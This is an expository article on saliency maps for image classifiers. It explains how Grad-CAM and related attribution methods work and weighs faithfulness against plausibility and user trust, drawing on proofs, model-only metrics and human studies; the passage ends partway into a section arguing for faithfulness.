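# Faithfulness and User Trust as Goals for Saliency Maps in Computer Vision

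## What saliency maps are and what is asked of them

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers that score how much each region of a picture contributed to a computer vision model's output. Software usually draws the array as a coloured overlay on the picture, so many papers call it a heatmap. Another common name is attribution map. An attribution method is the procedure that produces the map from a model and an image. Such methods have spread widely. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, Grad-CAM had about 23,500 citations and LIME had about 23,000.

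Some researchers judge a saliency map by whether it reflects what the model computed, and others by whether it helps people decide when to trust the model and identify where it fails. A map that meets the first criterion may seem likely to meet the second, since people can hardly judge a model well from a false account of it. Researchers have tested this assumption with proofs, measurements on models alone, and experiments on people.

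### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns this grid into one number for each possible class. Most work on saliency maps concerns convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one, which takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters across the image, each a patch of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results, so the sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative sums to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The layer produces 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers,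 one for each filter. Each grid, called a feature map, records where and how strongly one pattern occurs in the image.

Four more layers each repeat the operation on the feature maps from the layer below. The grids shrink and the patterns become more complex. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. Not every feature map tracks an object, however, and one in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the photographs' subjects.

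The last layers combine the final feature maps into a class score, or logit, for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The prediction is the class with the highest score. If the only classes are "husky", with a score of 4, and "wolf", with a score of 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the wolf score drops to 0 and the husky score stays at 4, the probability of "husky" rises to 98%, although the evidence for a husky has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses class scores rather than probabilities for this reason, and many attribution methods do the same.

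A training procedure sets the filters by adjusting all the network's weights, step by step, to reduce errors on labelled photographs (1.3 million in 1,000 classes for the network of Zeiler and Fergus). Because the procedure only reduces these errors, a network can learn to respond to snow in the background if snow predicts the label as well as the animal's shape does. The network's output is a label with a probability, which doesn't show whether the network responded to the snow or the animal. A saliency map marks the pixels or patches responsible for the score of one class in one image.

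### How attribution methods produce a map

The simplest method measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This is the gradient of the score, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient and kept the largest across the three colour channels. The bright spots on their maps are the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

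Gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Beyond about 50 copies, the result hardly changes. The averaged map looks cleaner but may not be more accurate, because the specks might correctly describe what the network does, as Smilkov and colleagues granted. They had no ground truth to check against, so they compared maps by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background.

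Gradients have a second weakness, called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit for an output that it plainly produced. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight path to the real image $x$:

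$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output. The credits always add up to the difference between the output $F$ for the image and for the baseline. But they also depend on the baseline, so when it is black, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever its role.

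Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes the backward pass. At each ReLU it discards negative gradients, which belong to neurons that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true one. The maps are sharp, and Kares and colleagues observe that they seem to pick out mostly edges.

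Other methods change the image instead of using the gradient. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and, with the ball still visible, changed the network's top label to "tennis ball".

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides an image into superpixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of these patches, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues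 acknowledge that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of patches can explain that label, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

Class activation maps use the feature maps directly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt networks so that each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, added up over all positions. Leaving out the final addition gives a map:

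$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The values of $M_c$ sum exactly to the class score, but the grid is coarse (14 by 14 cells in some of their networks), and software has to stretch it to the size of the photograph. Rebuilding the network usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which avoids the rebuilding by taking the weights from gradients.

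These methods measure different things. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, Integrated Gradients gives each part of the input a share of the output, and occlusion measures the effect of hiding a patch. The saturated input above scores 0 by the first measure and 1 by the second, and both scores are correct. "How much a region counted" therefore has no single meaning, which makes it harder to say what an accurate map would be.

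### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the two for language models, and the distinction applies unchanged to images. They treat a heatmap as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. They also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

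Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. A person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, and a person who does not know can only report whether the map looks reasonable, which is a judgment of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

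User trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model. Researchers measure it by ratings or by behaviour, and the two can differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for what people do with the model's advice. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, but a trust rating alone does not show whether either is happening. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it.

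Papers on explanation often aim to increase trust, but *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) explains why more trust is not always better. In its account, a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some contract, such as giving correct labels, and accept a risk because of that belief. The model is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract. A person's trust may not match the model's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Calibrated trust is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not, so an explanation can succeed by making people distrust a bad model.

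Their definition of warranted trust goes further by considering the cause of trust as well as its level. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness produced it, so that a change in trustworthiness could change the trust. If a user trusts a model because of its attractive screen design, that trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. The user would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse and the design stayed the same. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again.

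Failure-finding means using saliency maps to detect a model's wrong predictions or faults. It overlaps with calibrated trust, but a developer can look for the model's faults without relying on the model.

### A classifier that goes by the snow

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow and every husky stands on grass. It learns to output "wolf" when there is snow and "husky" when there is none. (Ribeiro and colleagues built a real classifier of this kind.) It makes no mistakes on new photographs from the same collection. A ranger then uses it to sort trail-camera pictures, many too dim to tell the two animals apart by eye. Each label comes with a saliency map.

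If the map marks the snow, the ranger sees that the label "wolf" rests on irrelevant evidence and trusts the classifier less. That doubt is justified when the animal is a husky, but when it is a wolf, the ranger may wrongly dismiss a correct label. The maps look alike in both cases, so a faithful map here does not separate the right prediction from the wrong one. It lowers trust in both because it exposes a fault in the model. The ranger benefits later, when they can predict that the classifier will mislabel huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues hold that trust in a model's correctness consists in having such patterns available, and that even a model no more accurate than a coin toss becomes more useful once people know where it tends to be right.

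If the map marks the animal, the ranger sees a sensible label and a sensible highlight on the wolf photograph and trusts the classifier more, which does no harm in that case. On the husky photograph, the highlighted ears and muzzle make the wrong label look well reasoned, and the ranger may well accept it. Even if someone notices the mistake, the map can lead the developer to conclude that the classifier confused two similar-looking animals and to collect more close-ups of huskies, when the training set needed huskies in snow.

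Their definition of warranted trust suggests an experiment that distinguishes the two maps, in which the classifier is replaced with a repaired one that does rely on the animal. A faithful method's highlight moves from the snow to the animal, and the ranger's trust can rise with it. A method that marks the animal regardless produces the same picture for both classifiers, so the trust it creates cannot depend on which one is running. For the repaired classifier, the map on the animal is both faithful and plausible, so nobody can tell from one plausible map whether it is also faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) warns that relying on visual assessment alone can mislead. The SmoothGrad paper's visual comparison favoured highlights on the object, and the same comparison would have led to choosing the wrong map for the original classifier.

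The wolf example is an easy case for faithfulness because everybody knows that snow does not make an animal a wolf. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues point out that an explanation builds trust in a model's reasoning only if the user understands that reasoning and already has a view of what good reasoning would be. A layperson shown a faithful map of a chest scan has no such view. Background can also be fair evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly for which the attributions fall partly on the leaf, and a user who treated every highlight off the object as a fault might distrust a sound prediction. A faithful map is therefore not enough for calibrated trust; the user also needs some knowledge of the task.

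### Three stages, three uses

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation depends on how well the model performs compared with people. When AI is clearly weaker than people, explanations should expose its failures so that researchers know what to improve; their example in 2016 was answering questions about pictures. When AI is about as good as people and ready for use, as in image classification on a set of well-covered categories, explanations should establish appropriate trust. When AI is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations should help people learn to make better decisions.

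The scheme is useful because it allows a map to be good for one purpose and poor for another. It is less clear whether anyone can tell which stage a model has reached. The snow classifier's score on the original collection puts it in the second stage, but it would label every husky at a snowy kennel a wolf. Whatever its accuracy, somebody has to look for failures before asking users to trust it. Faithfulness probably matters most in the third stage, because a learner who studies the ears and muzzle based on an unfaithful map learns a rule that the model never used.

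## Class discrimination and resolution as criteria for a good map

Selvaraju and colleagues set two criteria for a good visual explanation. It should be class-discriminative, meaning it locates the target class, and high-resolution, meaning it captures fine detail. Their example is a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided Backpropagation outlines both animals sharply, but its map for "boxer", the dog's breed, is almost identical to its map for "tiger cat". A class activation map highlights only the animal in question, but is too blurry to show details such as ears or stripes.

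Both criteria are close to plausibility, because a person can check them by comparing the map with the photograph, without considering what the model computed or whether anyone should trust it. Class discrimination still has some bearing on faithfulness. If the "boxer" score depends on the dog and the "tiger cat" score on the cat, a method that produces the same map for both scores is wrong about at least one of them. But a method can discriminate between classes without being faithful. A program that found the named animal and coloured it in, without running the classifier, would separate the classes perfectly.

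### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM needs a trained network, an image and a class $c$. The network processes the image and produces the feature maps $A^k$ of each convolutional layer and the class score $y^c$ before the softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they expect its feature maps to respond to object parts and retain spatial information, which the later fully connected layers lose.

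A backward pass then computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, not every pixel. At row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$ it is $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which is negative if a stronger activation there would lower the score. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

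A feature map that responds to whiskers should get a positive weight for "tiger cat" and perhaps a negative one for "boxer". Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results up cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The resulting map has the same grid size as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 for VGG-16, the network used in most of the paper's experiments. Software then rescales the values and enlarges the grid to cover the photograph.

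In the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt for class activation maps, the class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. The gradient at every cell is the class weight divided by $Z$, so Grad-CAM recovers these weights up to a constant, which the rescaling removes. The score need not belong to an object class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it the colour of a fire hydrant. The map highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

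Cells with negative totals count against the class, often because they contain something else. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept the negative totals, the localisation error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

A toy network with only two feature maps, each 2 by 2, shows how the maps for two classes separate. The cat sits at the top left of the photograph and the dog at the bottom right:

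$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Feature map 1 responds strongly to the cat and weakly to the dog, which also has fur. Feature map 2 responds only to the dog. Suppose the gradients of the "cat" score for feature map 1 are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The weight of feature map 1 is their average, 1. Suppose the weight of feature map 2 is −0.5. The top-left total is then 1 × 4 = 4, and the bottom-right total is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, which is set to 0. For "dog", suppose the two weights are swapped. The top-left total is then −0.5 × 4 = −2, which is set to 0, and the bottom-right total is −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 3.5.

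$$L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each map now covers one animal, although feature map 1 responded to both. The negative weight removed the dog from the cat's map. But on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell would cover 112 by 112 pixels, so the map doesn't show whether the ears or the tail produced the 4.

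The averaging step also throws information away. Gradients of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same weight as four gradients of 1, although in the first case the pattern matters five times as much at the top left as anywhere else. (HiResCAM, a later method, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient.)

Rescaling also hides how strongly the model favours a class. If every weight in the example were a thousand times smaller, the map would look the same. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 was almost certain it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. The researchers count this as robustness, and the maps may well explain those two class scores correctly. But a user who saw only the cat map could easily conclude that the model had recognised a cat, when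 it had given "tiger cat" a probability of practically zero.

### Guided Grad-CAM: detail from a second map

To meet both criteria, Selvaraju and colleagues stretch the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map, which produces a map they call Guided Grad-CAM. Suppose Guided Backpropagation gives 0.9 to the edge of the cat's ear, 0.1 to its flank and 0.9 to the edge of the dog's ear. Multiplying by the cat map above (and ignoring the smoothing from stretching) gives 3.6, 0.4 and 0, so the dog disappears and the cat keeps its outline.

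On the real photograph, the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Selvaraju and colleagues take the stripes to be important for predicting that variety of cat, but the calculation does not establish this. Grad-CAM determines which part of the photograph is visible, and Guided Backpropagation adds detail that is nearly the same for every class. A map for another breed of cat, centred on the same cells, would probably show the same stripes. The map therefore distinguishes classes only at the scale of Grad-CAM's cells, although its pixel-level detail also looks class-specific. Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Grad-CAM also fails a randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when the model's weights are scrambled.

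### How much detail a grid can show

Resolution can sound like a matter of looks. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, show that it limits what a map can get right. A map has one value per cell before stretching. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image covers about

$$n = \rho H W$$

cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The brightest point of the stretched map always lies at the centre of a cell. A small object can fall between the centres, and then no choice of weights puts the peak on it. An object at least two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put the safe minimum at about four cells.

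One test of Grad-CAM's resolution used brain scans on which specialists had outlined the tumours. The classifier labelled 97.9% of the scans correctly and did especially well on pituitary tumours. These are small, covering on average 1.41% of the image, or 0.90 cells of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of those scans, about as often as a randomly chosen pixel would. For meningiomas, which cover about three cells, the figure was 46.9%. Poor resolution can therefore damage trust in a very accurate classifier, since a doctor who relied on the pituitary maps might reject this one.

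With Grad-CAM's averaged weights, using an earlier layer gives a finer map but worse localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, because these respond to local features and not to whole parts of objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined a 30 by 30 layer with the 8 by 8 one. The share of scans with the peak inside the tumour fell from 20.5% to 18.7% with a single weight per feature map, as in Grad-CAM, but rose from 25.8% to 43.3% when each cell kept its own weight.

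### What crowd workers saw in the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested class discrimination on 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They used photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset containing exactly two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. For each task, workers saw a map for one of the two, without the photograph, and chose which object it depicted. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four methods, with nine answers for each map.

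Workers named the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, and 53.33% with Zeiler and Fergus's Deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backpropagation. In a shorter version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues specify that the answer options were the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM beat guessing by 11 points. Its lead over Guided Backpropagation was 17 points, partly because Guided Backpropagation scored below the guessing level. That shortfall may be noise, since 90 images leave a standard error of about 5 points if workers tended to agree about each image.

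The result supports the claim that Guided Grad-CAM separates classes better, though workers still got nearly four answers in ten wrong. The study did not test faithfulness, since the program that colours in the named animal would have scored close to 100%. It also left out plain Grad-CAM, whose maps are coloured blobs without a photograph underneath. The task tested resolution and class discrimination together, because workers needed enough detail in the map to recognise a horse.

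A second study tested whether the maps help people judge a model. In it, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network. VGG-16 is the better classifier, with a mean average precision (an accuracy score for labelling images) of 79.09 on PASCAL, against 69.20 for AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so that workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. Workers saw one map from each network, in varying order, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

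This is evidence that maps can give untrained people information about a model's quality, because the two networks' predictions were identical and would have given them no reason to prefer either one. It is also evidence against putting much weight on class discrimination. Guided Backpropagation fails that criterion badly, but its maps still produced an average rating of 1.00. Adding class discrimination raised the rating by 0.27 on a scale four points wide.

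The study's evidence is narrower than its conclusion, because it compared only one pair of networks. VGG-16 differs from AlexNet in depth and filter size as well as in accuracy, and any of these might make its maps tidier. To show that people can pick out the better model from its maps, an experiment would need many pairs, including some in which the less accurate network has the tidier maps. One version of the paper also reproduces the screen on which participants chose which of two "robots" seemed more reasonable. That is a judgment of plausibility, and in this pair the network with the more reasonable-looking maps happened to be the better one.

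Using only correct predictions was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the maps, but it excluded the incorrect predictions on which calibrated trust depends. No worker saw a convincing map attached to a wrong label. The workers ranked two models, and their ratings don't show whether they would have relied less on VGG-16 when it was mistaken.

### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues expected faithfulness to trade off against readability. They measured faithfulness by the rank correlation between each method's map and a reference map made by occlusion, averaged over 2,510 PASCAL images. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the patches in the same order of importance, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

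Guided Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.261 and Grad-CAM 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. This ordering fits the paper's claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than Guided Backpropagation. However, the correlations are low. Even at the highest, one ranking accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps used as the reference. Occlusion and gradients measure different things, so two correct maps can differ. An occlusion map also depends on the size of the patch. For their illustrations, Selvaraju and colleagues compared six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and chose 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. The correlations therefore support a ranking of the methods, but they are too low to establish that any one map accurately describes the model.

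The test suggests that class discrimination and faithfulness go together, because multiplying Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM improved both. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *FD-CAM* that a map can have one without the other. They compare Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the class score changes when that feature map masks the image. For one photograph of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 gave "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%. Masking hardly changes such a low score, so Score-CAM's weights for "cat" carried little information. Its cat map failed to single out the cat, while Grad-CAM separated the two animals.

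The order reversed on faithfulness. Li and colleagues restored and deleted pixels in each map's order of importance, across 2,000 images, and tracked the predicted class's probability. Score-CAM scored 0.436 overall and Grad-CAM 0.424, where higher is better. The gap is small and may not matter to users of the maps. The mechanism is more persuasive than the scores, since a method can describe the predicted class well but have almost no information about a class that the model has ruled out.

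### Pointing at the object

The remaining evidence in the Grad-CAM paper concerns localisation and includes a version of the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For a class known to be in the image, the map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of that class. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, to be fair to coarse maps.

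Scores in this game need a baseline, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. Class activation maps scored 80.8% and 41.6% respectively, a clear improvement on the baseline but a much smaller one than a reader might assume from the PASCAL score alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues saw another weakness in the original pointing game. It tests only classes that are present in the image, so a method isn't penalized for highlighting a zebra when the user asks for a bird and there is no bird. In their version, each method produces maps for the network's top five predictions and may reject a class if its map is too faint. Rejecting an absent class counts as a hit. On COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, scored 60.30%. These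 scores combine locating present classes with rejecting absent ones, since even a threshold high enough to reject every map would score a hit for each absent class. They are not comparable with scores from the original game.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) points out that the pointing game and two other localisation measures assume a good map should overlap the box a person has drawn around the object. People draw the box without knowing what the model uses, which is a deeper problem for any score of this kind. Zhang and colleagues show a typical failure, a photograph in which the map for "sink" lit up the faucet. They explain that the network focused on the faucet because faucets and sinks often appear together. If the network did rely on the faucet, the map was correct even though the pointing game scored it as a miss.

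The scoring can also reward misleading maps. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method which favours the foreground will score well however the model behaves. If a classifier labels wolves by the snow, the pointing game would reward a misleading map that highlights the animal and penalise an accurate one that highlights the snow. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that maps pointing outside the box can be the most insightful, because they indicate that the classifier is using something unexpected. Selvaraju and colleagues found a gender bias this way, when maps for a classifier meant to tell doctors from nurses highlighted people's faces.

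In the brain scans, gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells (2.47 and 2.98), yet Grad-CAM's peak fell inside 9.4% of gliomas and 46.9% of meningiomas. Resolution cannot explain a difference that large. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier recognises gliomas partly by swelling in the surrounding tissue, which lies outside the specialists' outlines. If so, the maps for gliomas are better than their scores indicate. But the maps may simply be worse for gliomas, and a localisation score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

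Localisation has some value. Grad-CAM and c-MWP were explaining the same network, so if one points at the sink and the other at the faucet, they cannot both have found what mattered most, though the score doesn't show which one did. *Ablation Path Saliency* treats the pointing game only as a reasonable starting point for comparing settings of one method. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) proposes a better use, pairing the game with a test that alters the highlighted regions and checks whether the classifier's output changes. If the output changes but the map's peak lies off the object, the miss probably reflects an odd but effective cue that the classifier has learned.

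This objection also applies to the definition of class discrimination, which combines two requirements. The first is that maps for different classes should differ when the model uses different evidence for them, and any faithful method should meet it. The second is that each map should highlight its own object, which a faithful map will do only if the model relies on that object. Ablation tests by Selvaraju and colleagues show that, even within Grad-CAM, localisation can improve while class discrimination worsens. Applying Guided Backpropagation's rule for negative gradients when computing the weights reduced the localisation error slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but made the maps less class-discriminative. Most ImageNet photographs contain one kind of object, so a map can locate it without distinguishing it from objects of other classes.

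### "Why this class?" and "why not that one?"

Class discrimination is easy when the classes are separate objects in the picture, such as a horse and a person. Many practical questions concern a single object, such as why a model answered "sports car" and not "convertible". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users misread maps because they are not told which question a map answers. They sort the questions along two axes. The first is whether an explanation is pointwise, giving the evidence for a class taken alone, or contrastive, giving the evidence that favours it over an alternative. The second is whether the target is a narrow class such as "husky" or a broad group such as dogs. Fur texture might explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose a dog over a cat.

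Grad-CAM can address each of these questions with a change to the score at the start. For a contrast between class $A$ and class $B$, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of

$$s_{A,B} = f_A - f_B$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two class scores. They also keep the negative totals, because those cells favour $B$. For a group, they add up the scores of its classes. Suppose one feature map responds to wheels, with a weight of 1 for "sports car" and 0.9 for "convertible", and another responds to a hard roof, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. If both are equally active, the ordinary map for "sports car" is brightest on the wheels. In the contrastive map the wheels have a weight of 0.1 and the roof has 1.4.

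The question a saliency map is meant to answer also affects its localisation score, as experiments by Zhang and colleagues show. Their c-MWP method is contrastive, meaning that it subtracts a map for "not this class" from the map for the class. With the same network, this subtraction raised the pointing-game score on PASCAL from 79.3% to 85.1%. But it also raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0% when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, because the contrastive map usually covered only the most distinctive part of the object. The maps with and without subtraction answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Grad-CAM and c-MWP differ in the same way, and any comparison between them partly reflects that difference.

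Elisha and colleagues propose four faithfulness metrics for the questions that older metrics neglect. Each metric blacks out the pixels that a map ranks highest, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracks the model's probabilities. The score is the area under the resulting curve. For the contrast between two classes, $A$ is the model's prediction and $B$ the runner-up from the same group. The map marks what favours $B$ over $A$, and the metric is

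$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are probabilities, and $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels. If the map is faithful, removing those pixels takes away the support for $B$ and leaves $f_A$ much higher than $f_B$. The table lists all four metrics and the results for three methods, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 on PASCAL images.

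| Metric | Example question | What raises the score | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | The prediction stays ahead once the runner-up's evidence is gone | 25.45 | 22.79 | 13.76 |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | The class becomes less probable and the rest of its group more so | 5.23 | 4.65 | 2.79 |
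| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | The classes in the group become less probable on average | 46.48 | 42.14 | 27.59 |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | One group becomes less probable and the other more so | 36.35 | 32.97 | 23.22 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) extends Integrated Gradients to the inner layers of a network. It came first on every metric, for all four models and all three image collections. Grad-CAM was usually second on convolutional networks, but a version of it came last on all four metrics on vision transformers, which are newer networks that do not rely on convolution. Grad-CAM's good results on VGG-16 in 2016 therefore do not reliably predict how well it works on other architectures.

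Three of the four people who devised these metrics had also helped devise IIA. That does not make the ranking wrong, and IIA also led on deletion, an older metric. But it ranked third on CDROP, an earlier contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. Judging a metric by whether it favours maps that look right makes plausibility the standard again.

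They also conclude from the higher PGS and CGS scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas don't support comparisons between rows. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average drop in PGS can't exceed 0.2. A score of 46 therefore can't be a plain percentage, and there is no reason to expect the other rows to use the same scale. Comparisons between methods within a row are sound.

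Elisha and colleagues describe their framework as aligned with users, but they ran these experiments only on models. The experiments did not test whether people ask these questions of a map, or whether they are better at judging a model when the map answers the right one. The distinction between questions does matter for trust. Suppose the snow classifier had classes for cats and bears besides "wolf" and "husky". A faithful map for the group "dog-like animals" might highlight the animal's muzzle, while a faithful map for "wolf and not husky" would highlight the snow. A ranger who took the group map as an explanation for the choice of "wolf" would trust the classifier for a reason unrelated to that choice.

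## Arguments and proofs about which goal comes first

Researchers who compare attribution methods have to decide what makes one map better than another. Some put faithfulness first, some put usefulness first, and others think the best map is a compromise because the two goals conflict. There are good arguments for each view, and proofs about particular methods settle some of the disagreements.

### The case for faithfulness

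People treat a saliency map as a description of the model and act on it. A persuasive but unfaithful map can therefore do harm that its users don't notice, as when a judge mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's approval of an explanation must not be used to measure its faithfulness. They also rule out comparing explanations with human-provided answers, such as regions marked by hand, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

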